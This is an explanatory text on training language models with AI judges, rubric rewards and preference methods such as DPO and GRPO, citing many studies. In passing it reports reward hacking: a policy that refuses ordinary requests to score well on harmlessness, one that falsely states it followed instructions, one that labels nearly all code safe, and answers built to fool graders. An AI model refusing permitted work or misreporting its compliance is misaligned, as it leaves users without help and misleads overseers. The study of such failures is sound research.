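An AI judge is most useful when the developer can state the standard in words and comparing answers is easier than writing a good one. For example, a company that wants its letters to be warm but brief can give the judge a description of that tone and a few approved letters, then have it compare new drafts. Stored human choices are better for a style that customers recognise but nobody has managed to describe.

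An AI judge is also suited to assessing helpfulness when the evidence is in the text. It can check whether an explanation of Maya's apples skips a step, uses words too difficult for an eight-year-old or ignores part of the question. It is a poor choice for checking facts outside its knowledge or calculations that a program could verify, because it may rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

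AI judges are also promising for training a model to follow refusal rules, since the developer usually has to write those rules down anyway. Lee and colleagues' largest gain over human feedback was on harmlessness. But a policy can get a perfect harmlessness score by refusing everything, so the training prompts also need to include ordinary requests for which the judge penalises refusal. The policy that wouldn't write about good habits shows that even this may fail in a long training run. That is a reason to introduce the judge late in training and to stop when human readers no longer see an improvement.

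Developers should be more cautious when a judge's bias could harm people affected by the policy's answers. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment. An AI judge could still compare drafts of a rejection letter for clarity and courtesy, but that doesn't qualify it to decide who gets the job.

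## Tasks that can be checked only in part

Many requests combine requirements that a program can check with qualities that require judgment. For example, a hospital may want a leaflet of up to 300 words for patients starting a new medicine. The leaflet has to state the correct dose, cite a source and use a kind tone, since readers may be frightened. A verifier would not measure the tone, and an AI judge that gives one overall verdict might miss a wrong dose. Developers can grade such answers with a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and choose a suitable check for each criterion.

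### Splitting the leaflet into criteria

Suppose the approved dose is one tablet twice a day. The table splits the hospital's request into seven criteria, with weights a developer might choose.

| Criterion | Weight | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | Reference answer: a model copies out the leaflet's dose, and code compares it with the approved one |
| Links to a source on the hospital's list | 1 | Code |
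| The source supports the advice on side effects | 2 | AI judge with the source's text as a reference |
| Has no more than 300 words | 1 | Code |
| Acknowledges that the reader may be worried | 2 | AI judge |
| Doesn't blame the reader or talk down to them | 2 | AI judge |
| Encourages the reader to ask for help | 2 | AI judge |

Citing a source needs two criteria because code can confirm that a link is present but not that the linked page supports the advice. Kindness needs three because a judge can more easily check for something specific, such as a sentence about the reader's worry, than rate kindness in general.

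Code can't find the dose by searching for a fixed phrase, since one leaflet may have "twice a day" and another "one in the morning and one at night". A language model therefore has to extract the dose first. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to grade answers to questions about images. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of the one in the answer.

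The Huawei researchers tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit to two kinds of bad answer.

| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Undeserved credit when the final answer is missing | Undeserved credit for answers designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value hidden, code makes the comparison | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
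| Correct value visible to the model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three methods are about equally accurate on ordinary answers and differ only on the bad ones. Even the first method gives undeserved credit to 18% of the answers designed to fool it.

### Scoring two drafts

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward by taking the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

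$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights in the leaflet's rubric add up to 15.

Draft A gives the correct dose, links to a source that supports its advice, and is 280 words long, but its tone is cold. It meets the first four criteria and scores $(5+2+1+1)/15 = 0.60$. Draft B tells the patient to take two tablets twice a day, which is double the approved dose, but it meets all the other criteria and scores $10/15 = 0.67$.

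Draft B scores higher even though the dose has the largest single weight, because the three criteria for kindness have a larger combined weight. If GRPO compared only these two drafts, their average score would be 0.63, and the update would make Draft B's overdose more likely.

The developer could give the dose more weight. But for a draft that gets only the dose right to outscore one that gets everything else right, the dose would need a weight of more than 10, the sum of all the other weights. The developer would also have to raise it again whenever someone added a criterion.

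### Making the dose mandatory

A gate sets the reward to zero when an answer fails a mandatory criterion and otherwise leaves the weighted score unchanged. With a gate on the dose, draft A still scores 0.60 and draft B scores 0. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. They also give no reward to answers that get stuck repeating text, mix languages or exceed the length limit.

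In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) rank answers by how many hard rules they satisfy. Graded qualities, such as vivid language, add a fraction less than 1, so they matter only between answers that satisfy the same number of rules. Good style therefore can't make up for a broken rule, but satisfying a different rule can. Suppose the dose, the link and the length are all hard rules. A draft with the wrong dose, a link and 290 words satisfies two of them, so it ranks above a draft with the correct dose, no link and 310 words, which satisfies only one.

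A penalty is another option. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, allows negative weights, which reduce the total without changing the maximum. With a penalty of 5 points for a wrong dose, draft B falls to $(10-5)/15 = 0.33$, below draft A. With a penalty of 10, it scores 0. Like a large weight, a penalty stops working if later criteria add enough points to offset it.

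Gates have drawbacks too. If the policy rarely gives the correct dose, most groups will contain only zeros and provide no training signal. A gate also makes mistakes in the dose check more serious, because a leaflet whose dose the extracting model misreads gets no credit for anything else. Gates therefore work best for requirements that the policy already meets fairly often and that the developer can check reliably, so kindness would be a poor choice.

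*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, points out that rubrics can also help when the final answer has a reliable check, because that check ignores the quality of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared their rubric rewards with ordinary RLVR on three sets of training questions. The rubrics raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average over 15 image benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than RLVR did. The two methods differed in their criteria, their grading and how scores were combined, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

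### A rubric against a single overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether training with a rubric produces a better policy than training with an overall rating from the same judge. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI models turned each reference answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the researchers updated the policy with GRPO.

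One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric lists both the formula and the safe dose as essential. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, missing an essential criterion invalidates an answer, but the score is a weighted sum, which doesn't enforce this. With the weights used in training, an answer that recommended all 780 could still earn about a third of the marks by applying the formula and using the patient's details.

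The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. Compared with a policy trained on ratings without a rubric, the resulting policy achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

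Another experiment, with training on part of HealthBench and testing on the rest, helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer.

| What the judge used to rate an answer | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
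| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Comparing answers with a reference answer gave about two thirds of the largest gain. A developer who already has good reference answers can therefore get much of the benefit without writing rubrics.

HealthBench may favour policies trained on rubrics, because it also grades answers with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, which could have increased this advantage. The objection applies less to the smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, whose questions have fixed answers.

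In another comparison on medical questions, a rubric helped the weaker judge more. It raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% when GPT-4o-mini was.

### Who writes the criteria

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the model-written rubrics that matched the human ones depended on expert knowledge in the reference answers. When various models wrote rubrics without those answers, policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. In the main experiment, the same four general criteria for every question also worked less well than criteria written for each question. A general criterion that answers should be correct doesn't include the facts needed to check them, such as the safe dose being 150.

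Many systems write criteria by comparing better answers with worse ones. This can miss requirements that all or none of the answers meet. For example, if every draft of a leaflet leaves out the source, comparing them may never show that one is needed. Liu and Wang instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write criteria from the request alone. Its rubrics included 31% of the criteria experts had written for chat requests and 47% of those for requests with precise instructions. The rubrics from two larger models that learned from comparisons included at most 29% and 44%, respectively.

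Liu and Wang then trained their rubric-writing model further, rewarding it for rubrics that ranked people's preferred answers first. The share of expert criteria that its rubrics covered fell to 27% for chat and 39% for precise instructions. The model often dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy. The rubrics still ranked answers about as well as before, and policies trained on them did about as well overall. A developer who measures only how well rubrics rank answers may therefore not notice that the rubrics omit some of the task's requirements.

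Other evidence favours showing the rubric writer some answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a difficult test for AI judges. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone. Its accuracy was 66.8% when it read sample answers before writing the rubrics.

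The two studies measured different things, and Liu and Wang trained their model to write rubrics, whereas GPT-4o was only following a prompt. Sample answers seem useful for finding differences in quality, but they are a risky source of mandatory requirements. For the leaflet, the hospital itself should write the rule about the dose.

### Vague and overlapping criteria

A criterion that almost every answer meets gives little guidance. If all eight answers in a group count as "helpful", that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and leaves the advantages unchanged. When more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, Shen and colleagues have a model split it into narrower ones. They also discard criteria that favour answers from a small Llama model over those from GPT-4o, assuming that GPT-4o's answers are better.

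Overlapping criteria can also reward the same quality more than once. One warm opening sentence might satisfy all three of the leaflet's criteria for kindness and earn six points. Shen and colleagues compare this to a doctor who treats two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence.

They show mathematically why this matters. Under their assumptions, the probability that a rubric picks the worse of two answers is at most $e^{-\Xi/2}$, where

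$$\Xi=\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

Here $w$ contains the weights and $\mu$ measures how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the criteria's errors are and how much they coincide. A larger $\Xi$ gives a stronger guarantee.

Suppose two equally informative criteria each have weight 1 and error variance 1, and their errors are independent. Then $\Xi=(2\mu)^2/2=2\mu^2$. Adding an exact copy of one criterion gives $\Xi=(3\mu)^2/(2^2+1)=1.8\mu^2$. The copy weakens the guarantee, even though the copied criterion is sensible, because its errors now count twice.

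Shen and colleagues propose adjusting the weights for these overlaps, which they can estimate without knowing which answers are better. On JudgeBench, their split and filtered rubrics reached 70.0% accuracy with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a model and 73.3% with adjusted weights. The last improvement is about three of the 350 pairs, so splitting and filtering the criteria probably matters more than adjusting their weights.

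### Judges that can run code

AI judges can be bad at judging length. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the chatbot answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A few lines of code can count the leaflet's words exactly.

A developer can write such checks in advance for a known task, but requests to a general assistant vary too much for that. Liu and Wang therefore give the judge a Python interpreter and let it decide which criteria need a program. In one example, a user asks for advice on choosing a college that includes the letter "p" at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. The judge with Python counted the letters and chose the correct answer in all six runs. A judge that could only read the answers chose the wrong one in all six, although it applied essentially the same rule.

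Liu and Wang tested how the choice of judge affects training by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different judges. They measured how often the model followed every instruction in a request on the IFEval benchmark. Before this training, it did so 72.1% of the time. Training with their judge raised this to 76.0%, but training with Rubric-ARM, the judge that had miscounted the letters, lowered it to 63.4%.

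After training with Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 56 of its 541 answers with a statement that it had followed the instructions, compared with one for the starting model. Its score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after a correction for style. For the leaflet, such a policy might add a note that the text is under 300 words instead of shortening it, but a program that counts the words would still detect the excess length.

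The lack of a Python interpreter can't be the whole explanation. A third judge, Rubric-RM, couldn't run code either, but the policy trained with it improved to 75.0% and claimed compliance only once. The judges also differed in their rubrics and in whether they compared answers or scored them separately. The experiment shows that a judge that can't run code can reward false claims of compliance, but not that it always will.

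### The same rubric with different judges

Training with two different judges can produce noticeably different policies even when both judges are given the same rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges in turn, using Gunjal and colleagues' questions and rubrics. Before training, the policy scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench.

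| Judge used in training | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

The gap between the best and worst judges, 0.043, is slightly larger than the worst judge's improvement over the untrained model. On science questions the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1, which was almost the best judge for medicine, produced the lowest science score.

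Training with some judges also led to very long answers. A separate test on 1,000 medical conversations cut answers off at about 4,000 characters. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached that limit in 97% of its answers, compared with 4% for the untrained model. It scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty during training reduced the share of answers that reached the limit from 43% to almost none, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. A developer who cares about length should therefore include it in the reward.

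Averaging the rewards from Gemini and DeepSeek didn't solve the problem. The resulting policy scored 0.307, between the scores of the policies trained with each judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues did better by ignoring answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed. They replaced each such answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, which made its advantage zero. This affected only about 5% of answers but raised the score to 0.347.

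Their best method also gives more weight to the more confident judge. It calculates the average and variance of each judge's ratings from the probability the judge assigns to each rating, then weights the average by $1/(1+\text{variance})$. If one judge assigns all its probability to 4 out of 5, its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its average is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is $(4\times1+3\times0.5)/1.5$, or about 3.7. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, this weighting and the rule about disagreements together produced a score of 0.364.

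The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, although a grader from another company gave similar rankings. On the 1,000-conversation test, the score was 0.314 when no answers were ignored, 0.273 when 2% were ignored and 0.330 when 5% were ignored. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs affect the scores, and the published margins of error for HealthBench don't cover those differences. On the science questions, where the researchers repeated each run five times, the gain over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

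Ignoring cases where the judges disagree can also remove important warnings. If only one judge notices that a leaflet omits a danger sign, the policy may not learn from that leaflet. This is another reason to check critical facts separately.

### A small training run

Rubric training can be cheap enough to try before committing to a larger project. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 prompts with detailed instructions. Experts wrote about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the model's answers against them. The grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per answer.

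The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes. The researchers tested the model every five steps on 81 other prompts and selected the version from step 25, which scored highest at 0.795. The model had scored 0.756 before training. The difference probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the version and to measure its gain.

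As a further check, the original and selected models both wrote new answers, which GPT-5.4-mini graded. The gain shrank to 0.023, which chance could easily explain ($p = 0.243$). Because both the answers and the judge had changed, this result can't show whether the trained model had adapted to Gemini's preferences. The run shows that this kind of training is affordable, but gives only weak evidence that it improved the model.

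### Why a rubric doesn't make grading objective

A rubric makes a judgement easier to inspect. The hospital can see that draft B failed on the dose, correct a criterion that the judge misread, or question the weight given to kindness. When the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version, the hospital can see less because the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

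AI judges can disagree even when they grade against separate yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research tools against criteria written by experts. The two judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Both ranked the tools in the same order, but the difference between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge.

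Agreement between judges wouldn't prove that the criteria were right. Two judges might always agree on whether a hospital leaflet acknowledges the reader's worry, while patients find the acknowledgement patronising. The hospital would have to ask patients whether the leaflet is kind.

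## What direct comparisons of the methods found

Most experiments that compare GRPO with DPO change at least two of three things at once: the training signal, the update rule and how recently the policy wrote the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison, in which they kept the signal the same and changed the update rule and how often the policy wrote new answers.

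### The same signal with stored or fresh answers

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a verifier and, in separate runs, on chat with a reward model. They excluded mathematical proofs, which a program can't check by matching answers, and multiple-choice mathematics questions, which a model can guess. The chat prompts were 1,000 requests users had sent to ChatGPT.

The DPO runs ranged from offline through semi-online to fully online. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests.

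| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement. Fetching new answers only once every 100 updates achieved the full improvement. The last four rows are too close to rank because their standard errors are more than a point on Math500 and about five points on AMC23. These errors were calculated from 50 sampled solutions per problem, not from repeated training runs.

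Two AI judges, an older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, graded the chat models on two benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
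| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers made a bigger difference here. Offline DPO achieved between a quarter and a half of online DPO's improvement, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO in three of the four comparisons, but one of the two judges rated GRPO higher on Arena-Hard.

Part of the benefit of online training on chat may come from more varied answers. The runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, or roughly 47 passes through the 1,000 requests at about 32 updates per pass. The offline run reused the same pairs on every pass, while the online runs used new answers. The online policies also wrote longer and longer answers, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. To allow for this, the team chose the version of each model with the best reward after a correction for length.

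Unusually, the starting model in this experiment wrote both answers in each offline pair, and the same program or reward model labelled those pairs and graded the fresh answers. The gap between offline and online DPO therefore measures the value of keeping the answers up to date. It doesn't show how pairs labelled by people would perform, or how a prompted AI judge would compare with either. A publisher with an archive of its editors' choices can't use the offline results to estimate the value of that archive.

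### Why online DPO and GRPO come out close

Suppose the policy writes just two answers to the question about Maya's apples, and one is right. The rewards are 1 and 0, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the directions that make the correct and the wrong answer more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides by neither the answer's length nor the standard deviation. For two fresh answers, its update is

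$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_c-g_r)$$

The DPO update for the same pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,(g_c-g_r)$$

where $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. Both updates point in the same direction. If the reference model is an exact copy of the current policy, both implicit rewards are 0, and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. DPO's update is then $\beta$ times GRPO's, a constant that a different learning rate can cancel out. In this sense online DPO is equivalent to GRPO with two answers per prompt.

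The equivalence is exact only if the developer copies the policy into the reference model before every update. With an older reference model, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already learned to separate, whereas GRPO gives every mixed pair the same weight. Numerical scores also break the equivalence, because GRPO's update grows with the gap between the two scores while DPO uses only their order. Dividing by response length, as the original GRPO does, would also break it.

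With a group of eight answers, GRPO moves the policy away from the average wrong answer and towards the average correct one. A randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer gives a noisier update, but its average direction is the same when the reference model is up to date. The larger group reduces the noise and gives more weight to problems where about half the answers are correct.

Sampling more than eight answers per problem didn't improve GRPO. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one made little difference to DPO. Adding the GRPO and DPO losses together also made little difference. The choice of reference model did matter. When the reference model stayed unchanged in the mathematics runs, online DPO's answers became very short and its reward fell.

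Yan and colleagues split DPO's update in a similar way. In their method, the chosen answer is an expert's solution and the policy writes the rejected one. The half of the update for the expert's solution is SFT with a changing weight. The other half is REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning update, with a negative reward. If the policy writes both answers, the first half becomes REINFORCE with a positive reward. Yan and colleagues also note that DPO weights each answer as a whole, while GRPO clips individual tokens, so the two can produce updates of very different sizes.

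Fresh sampling may also protect DPO from likelihood displacement. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, the probability of the chosen answers did not fall substantially, and adding an SFT term to keep it high did not help. A likely reason is that if probability shifts to wrong answers, the policy soon generates some of them and the verifier marks them wrong, a correction that offline training lacks.

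### Where offline DPO came close to GRPO

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to judge code. Each question contained two to five programs for the same task, and the model had to pick the only one that passed every test, without running any of them. The training signal was a hard verifier, because the researchers had already run the tests and could check each choice automatically.

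One study compared GRPO, with 16 fresh answers per question, to DPO on stored pairs, using the same number of updates for both. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher. The DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time and did worse than random guessing. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to less than seven points. GRPO chose the right program 80.5% of the time and DPO about 73.9%, compared with 32% for random guessing. Each update cost $36.99 with GRPO and $7.09 with DPO, including the cost of creating the pairs.

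The remaining advantage of GRPO's fresh answers depended on the type of question. On new problems similar to the training ones, it was about 5.5 points. The overall averages imply a gap of about 11 points across two harder evaluations, one with programs from stronger models than those in training and the other with programs edited to mislead a judge. But when the wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests, DPO scored 67.6% and GRPO 66.8%.

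The comparison also included two cheaper versions of GRPO. Limiting the 14-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning during training, instead of 16,000, reduced GRPO's cost to $8.56 per update, close to DPO's, but accuracy was only 62.7%. The other version sampled fresh answers but trained only on the correct ones, by imitation. It cost $12.91 per update and trailed full GRPO by about 12.6 points. For this model, ignoring wrong answers reduced accuracy more than training on stored answers, as DPO does.

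A third version sampled a large batch of answers and used it for several updates. It reached 75.3% at 14 billion parameters, five points below full GRPO, and used only 16% less compute. This seems to conflict with the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that using answers up to 100 updates old didn't reduce performance on mathematics. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used Llama, which doesn't write long reasoning, and an older form of GRPO.

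The update rule may matter more. Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO for all their semi-online runs and ran GRPO only with fresh answers. DPO's loss can use answers from any source. GRPO adjusts for older answers token by token, although its advantage applies to the whole answer, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that the proof behind PPO's adjustment doesn't carry over to GRPO. Both results could be right if DPO works better with older answers than GRPO does.

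*Aletheia* used only one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The broader pattern that fresh answers mattered less for larger models also appeared when the judges chose among 16 programs on LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark.

### Changing offline training to close the gap

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) argues that offline training can match online training if the developer changes the loss in two ways. The first is to replace the reference model every few updates with the policy from one update earlier. The second is to limit the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each token before computing the loss. Most experiments limited this ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48.

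They tested this on chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other models had written the stored answers, and one reward model scored both these and the fresh answers from the model being trained. Without the changes, training on fresh answers produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on stored ones, whether the loss was DPO, GRPO or KTO (a related loss that needs no pairs). With the changes, training on stored answers worked about as well as training on fresh ones. Replacing the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but it wasn't enough without the limit on token probabilities.

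Training on the quarter of stored answers that were least likely under the starting model gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. A developer can measure this likelihood before training, so it is a useful test of whether stored answers suit a particular model.

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling new answers once every 64 updates instead of at every update. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, which supports the idea that it works poorly with older answers. A modified version solved 59.3% of MATH-500 problems, the same as fully online GRPO (±1.9 points for each). Random rewards have also improved some Qwen2.5 models on this benchmark, which weakens this evidence. The run was also not fully offline, since the model still generated new answers at intervals.

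The changes are based on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under uncertainty. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues argue that training works better when it reflects people's distorted view of what a model is likely to write, and that GRPO's clipping already does this to some extent. But they assume that a pattern observed in gambles with money also applies to text, and their experiments didn't measure how people perceived the model's answers. The changes may instead work because a newer reference model lets the policy keep changing and the limit prevents large, noisy updates.

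The advantage of online training may also come from covering more of the answers a policy could give, or from putting more emphasis on writing good answers than on telling good ones from bad. These explanations don't involve human perception, and the success of the modified loss doesn't rule them out.

### Finding security flaws in code

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared the methods by training Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code, a task for which tests, the best-known verifier, are hard to build. The model saw each piece of code before and after a repair. An attempt counted as correct only if the model explained the flaw in the first version and recognised that it was gone from the second.

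| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.1% | 47.0% |

GRPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO in the table, but it was trained on a more detailed signal. For DPO, the model produced by SFT wrote eight answers to each question, and an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, used a description of the real flaw to mark each answer right or wrong. The GRPO run in the table used a finer score that also gave credit for locating the flaw and explaining it well. With only the right-or-wrong verdict as its reward, GRPO scored 18.8%, which is 1.8 points above DPO, so more than half of the original lead may have come from the finer score.

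The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the model and the data. DPO improved with more SFT beforehand, up to the maximum of five passes tested. GRPO did best after three passes. After five, its score was 9% lower in relative terms, apparently because the model had stopped producing varied answers. A comparison that starts both methods from the same SFT model could therefore favour either one, depending on how long the SFT ran.

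Removing questions that the model always or never answered correctly, a common step before GRPO, lowered GRPO's score from 18.8% to 16.0%, below DPO's. Most of the questions were very hard, and the filter removed many that the model might have learned to answer later.

A poor reward did more harm than either choice. On this task, DPO with carefully judged pairs beat GRPO with a crude reward. When the reward depended on naming the right type of flaw, the policy learned to call nearly all code safe. An earlier method that used GRPO and rewarded only a correct "vulnerable" or "safe" label scored 11.5%, worse than SFT alone.

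The judge seems to have been reliable. Li and colleagues checked 400 of its verdicts by hand and found one mistake. A different judge of similar size gave the GRPO model 20.9%, almost the same score as the first judge gave it. Both judges were given the correct answer, so they are probably harder for a policy to fool than a judge that has to work out the answer itself.

### Formal reasoning without a GRPO run

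In *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models translate a problem into a formal program and send it to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The models can revise the program after seeing the result. For SFT, the researchers used attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, that had a correct answer and a meaningful formal program. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer these attempts to failed or poorly supported ones.

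| Model and training | Average accuracy | All four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 85.6% | 64.1% |
| 4B, SFT | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| 4B, SFT then DPO | 97.0% | 91.7% |
| 27B, none | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| 27B, SFT | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B, SFT then DPO | 99.5% | 98.6% |

SFT accounts for most of the smaller model's improvement. To see what DPO added, the researchers compared it with continuing SFT for the same amount of training computation, and tested both 4B models on five hard benchmarks. The DPO model had a slightly higher average accuracy (60.3% against 59.1%), but both models solved about 44% of the problems on all four attempts. Some of the gain after a DPO stage may therefore come from training for longer.

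Ganguly and colleagues didn't test GRPO, so their results can't show whether fresh answers would have helped. They show how well training on stored data can work when a strong model writes the attempts and an automatic check removes the bad ones. The largest model was already near 100% on these benchmarks, which left little room for any method to do better.

### What fresh answers cost

The three studies that report costs for both kinds of training measured them in different ways.

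| Comparison | Stored answers | Fresh answers with GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 1.5B model | $5.95 per update | $7.81 per update | 1.3 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, 14B model | $7.09 per update | $36.99 per update | 5.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat, modified loss | About twice the time of ordinary offline GRPO | More than 12 times the time of ordinary offline GRPO | More than 6 |
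| Li and colleagues, security flaws | About 16 GPU-hours | About 384 GPU-hours | 24 |

The first ratio is small because creating the pairs takes about the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model being trained. With a small policy, that fixed amount offsets most of the saving. In the last row, the 16 GPU-hours cover both SFT and preference training, and the compute used to run the AI judge is not listed for either figure. The ratios can't be averaged into a general estimate of how much extra compute fresh answers need, but they suggest that stored answers save more when the policy is large or its answers are long.

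Semi-online training still uses some fresh answers, and it can save time because the model can write many of them in parallel. DPO also needs only two answers per prompt in memory for each update, whereas GRPO needs the whole group. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how much time or money they saved.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compared people's choices, a verifier's verdicts and an AI judge's rankings as training signals for the same model on the same task. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels but had no verifier, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a different signal for each task. It is therefore unclear how much of a method's success on mathematics or chat comes from its signal and how much from the task.

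The studies also differed in what they held equal. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used equal numbers of updates, and Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of examples, both of which let online training use more computation. Ganguly and colleagues matched training computation, but only between DPO and further SFT. With equal budgets, a developer could spend the money saved by offline DPO on more pairs, a larger model or more tuning runs, and the gap between DPO and GRPO might shrink or disappear.

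None of these experiments used people to grade the final answers in their main results. This matters little for arithmetic, but the chat results depend entirely on AI judges. If one of the training signals also came from an AI judge, the grader might share that judge's biases and favour the policy trained on its signal.

Explanations of school arithmetic would suit the missing experiment. A program can check the numerical answer, teachers can choose between stored explanations, and an AI judge can compare new ones. Other teachers could then grade the results without knowing which model wrote each explanation. Testing three signals with two update rules, on both stored and new explanations, would take 12 training runs, or 36 if each were run three times. Runs that use human choices between new explanations would be the hardest to organise, because teachers would have to keep reading throughout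 training.

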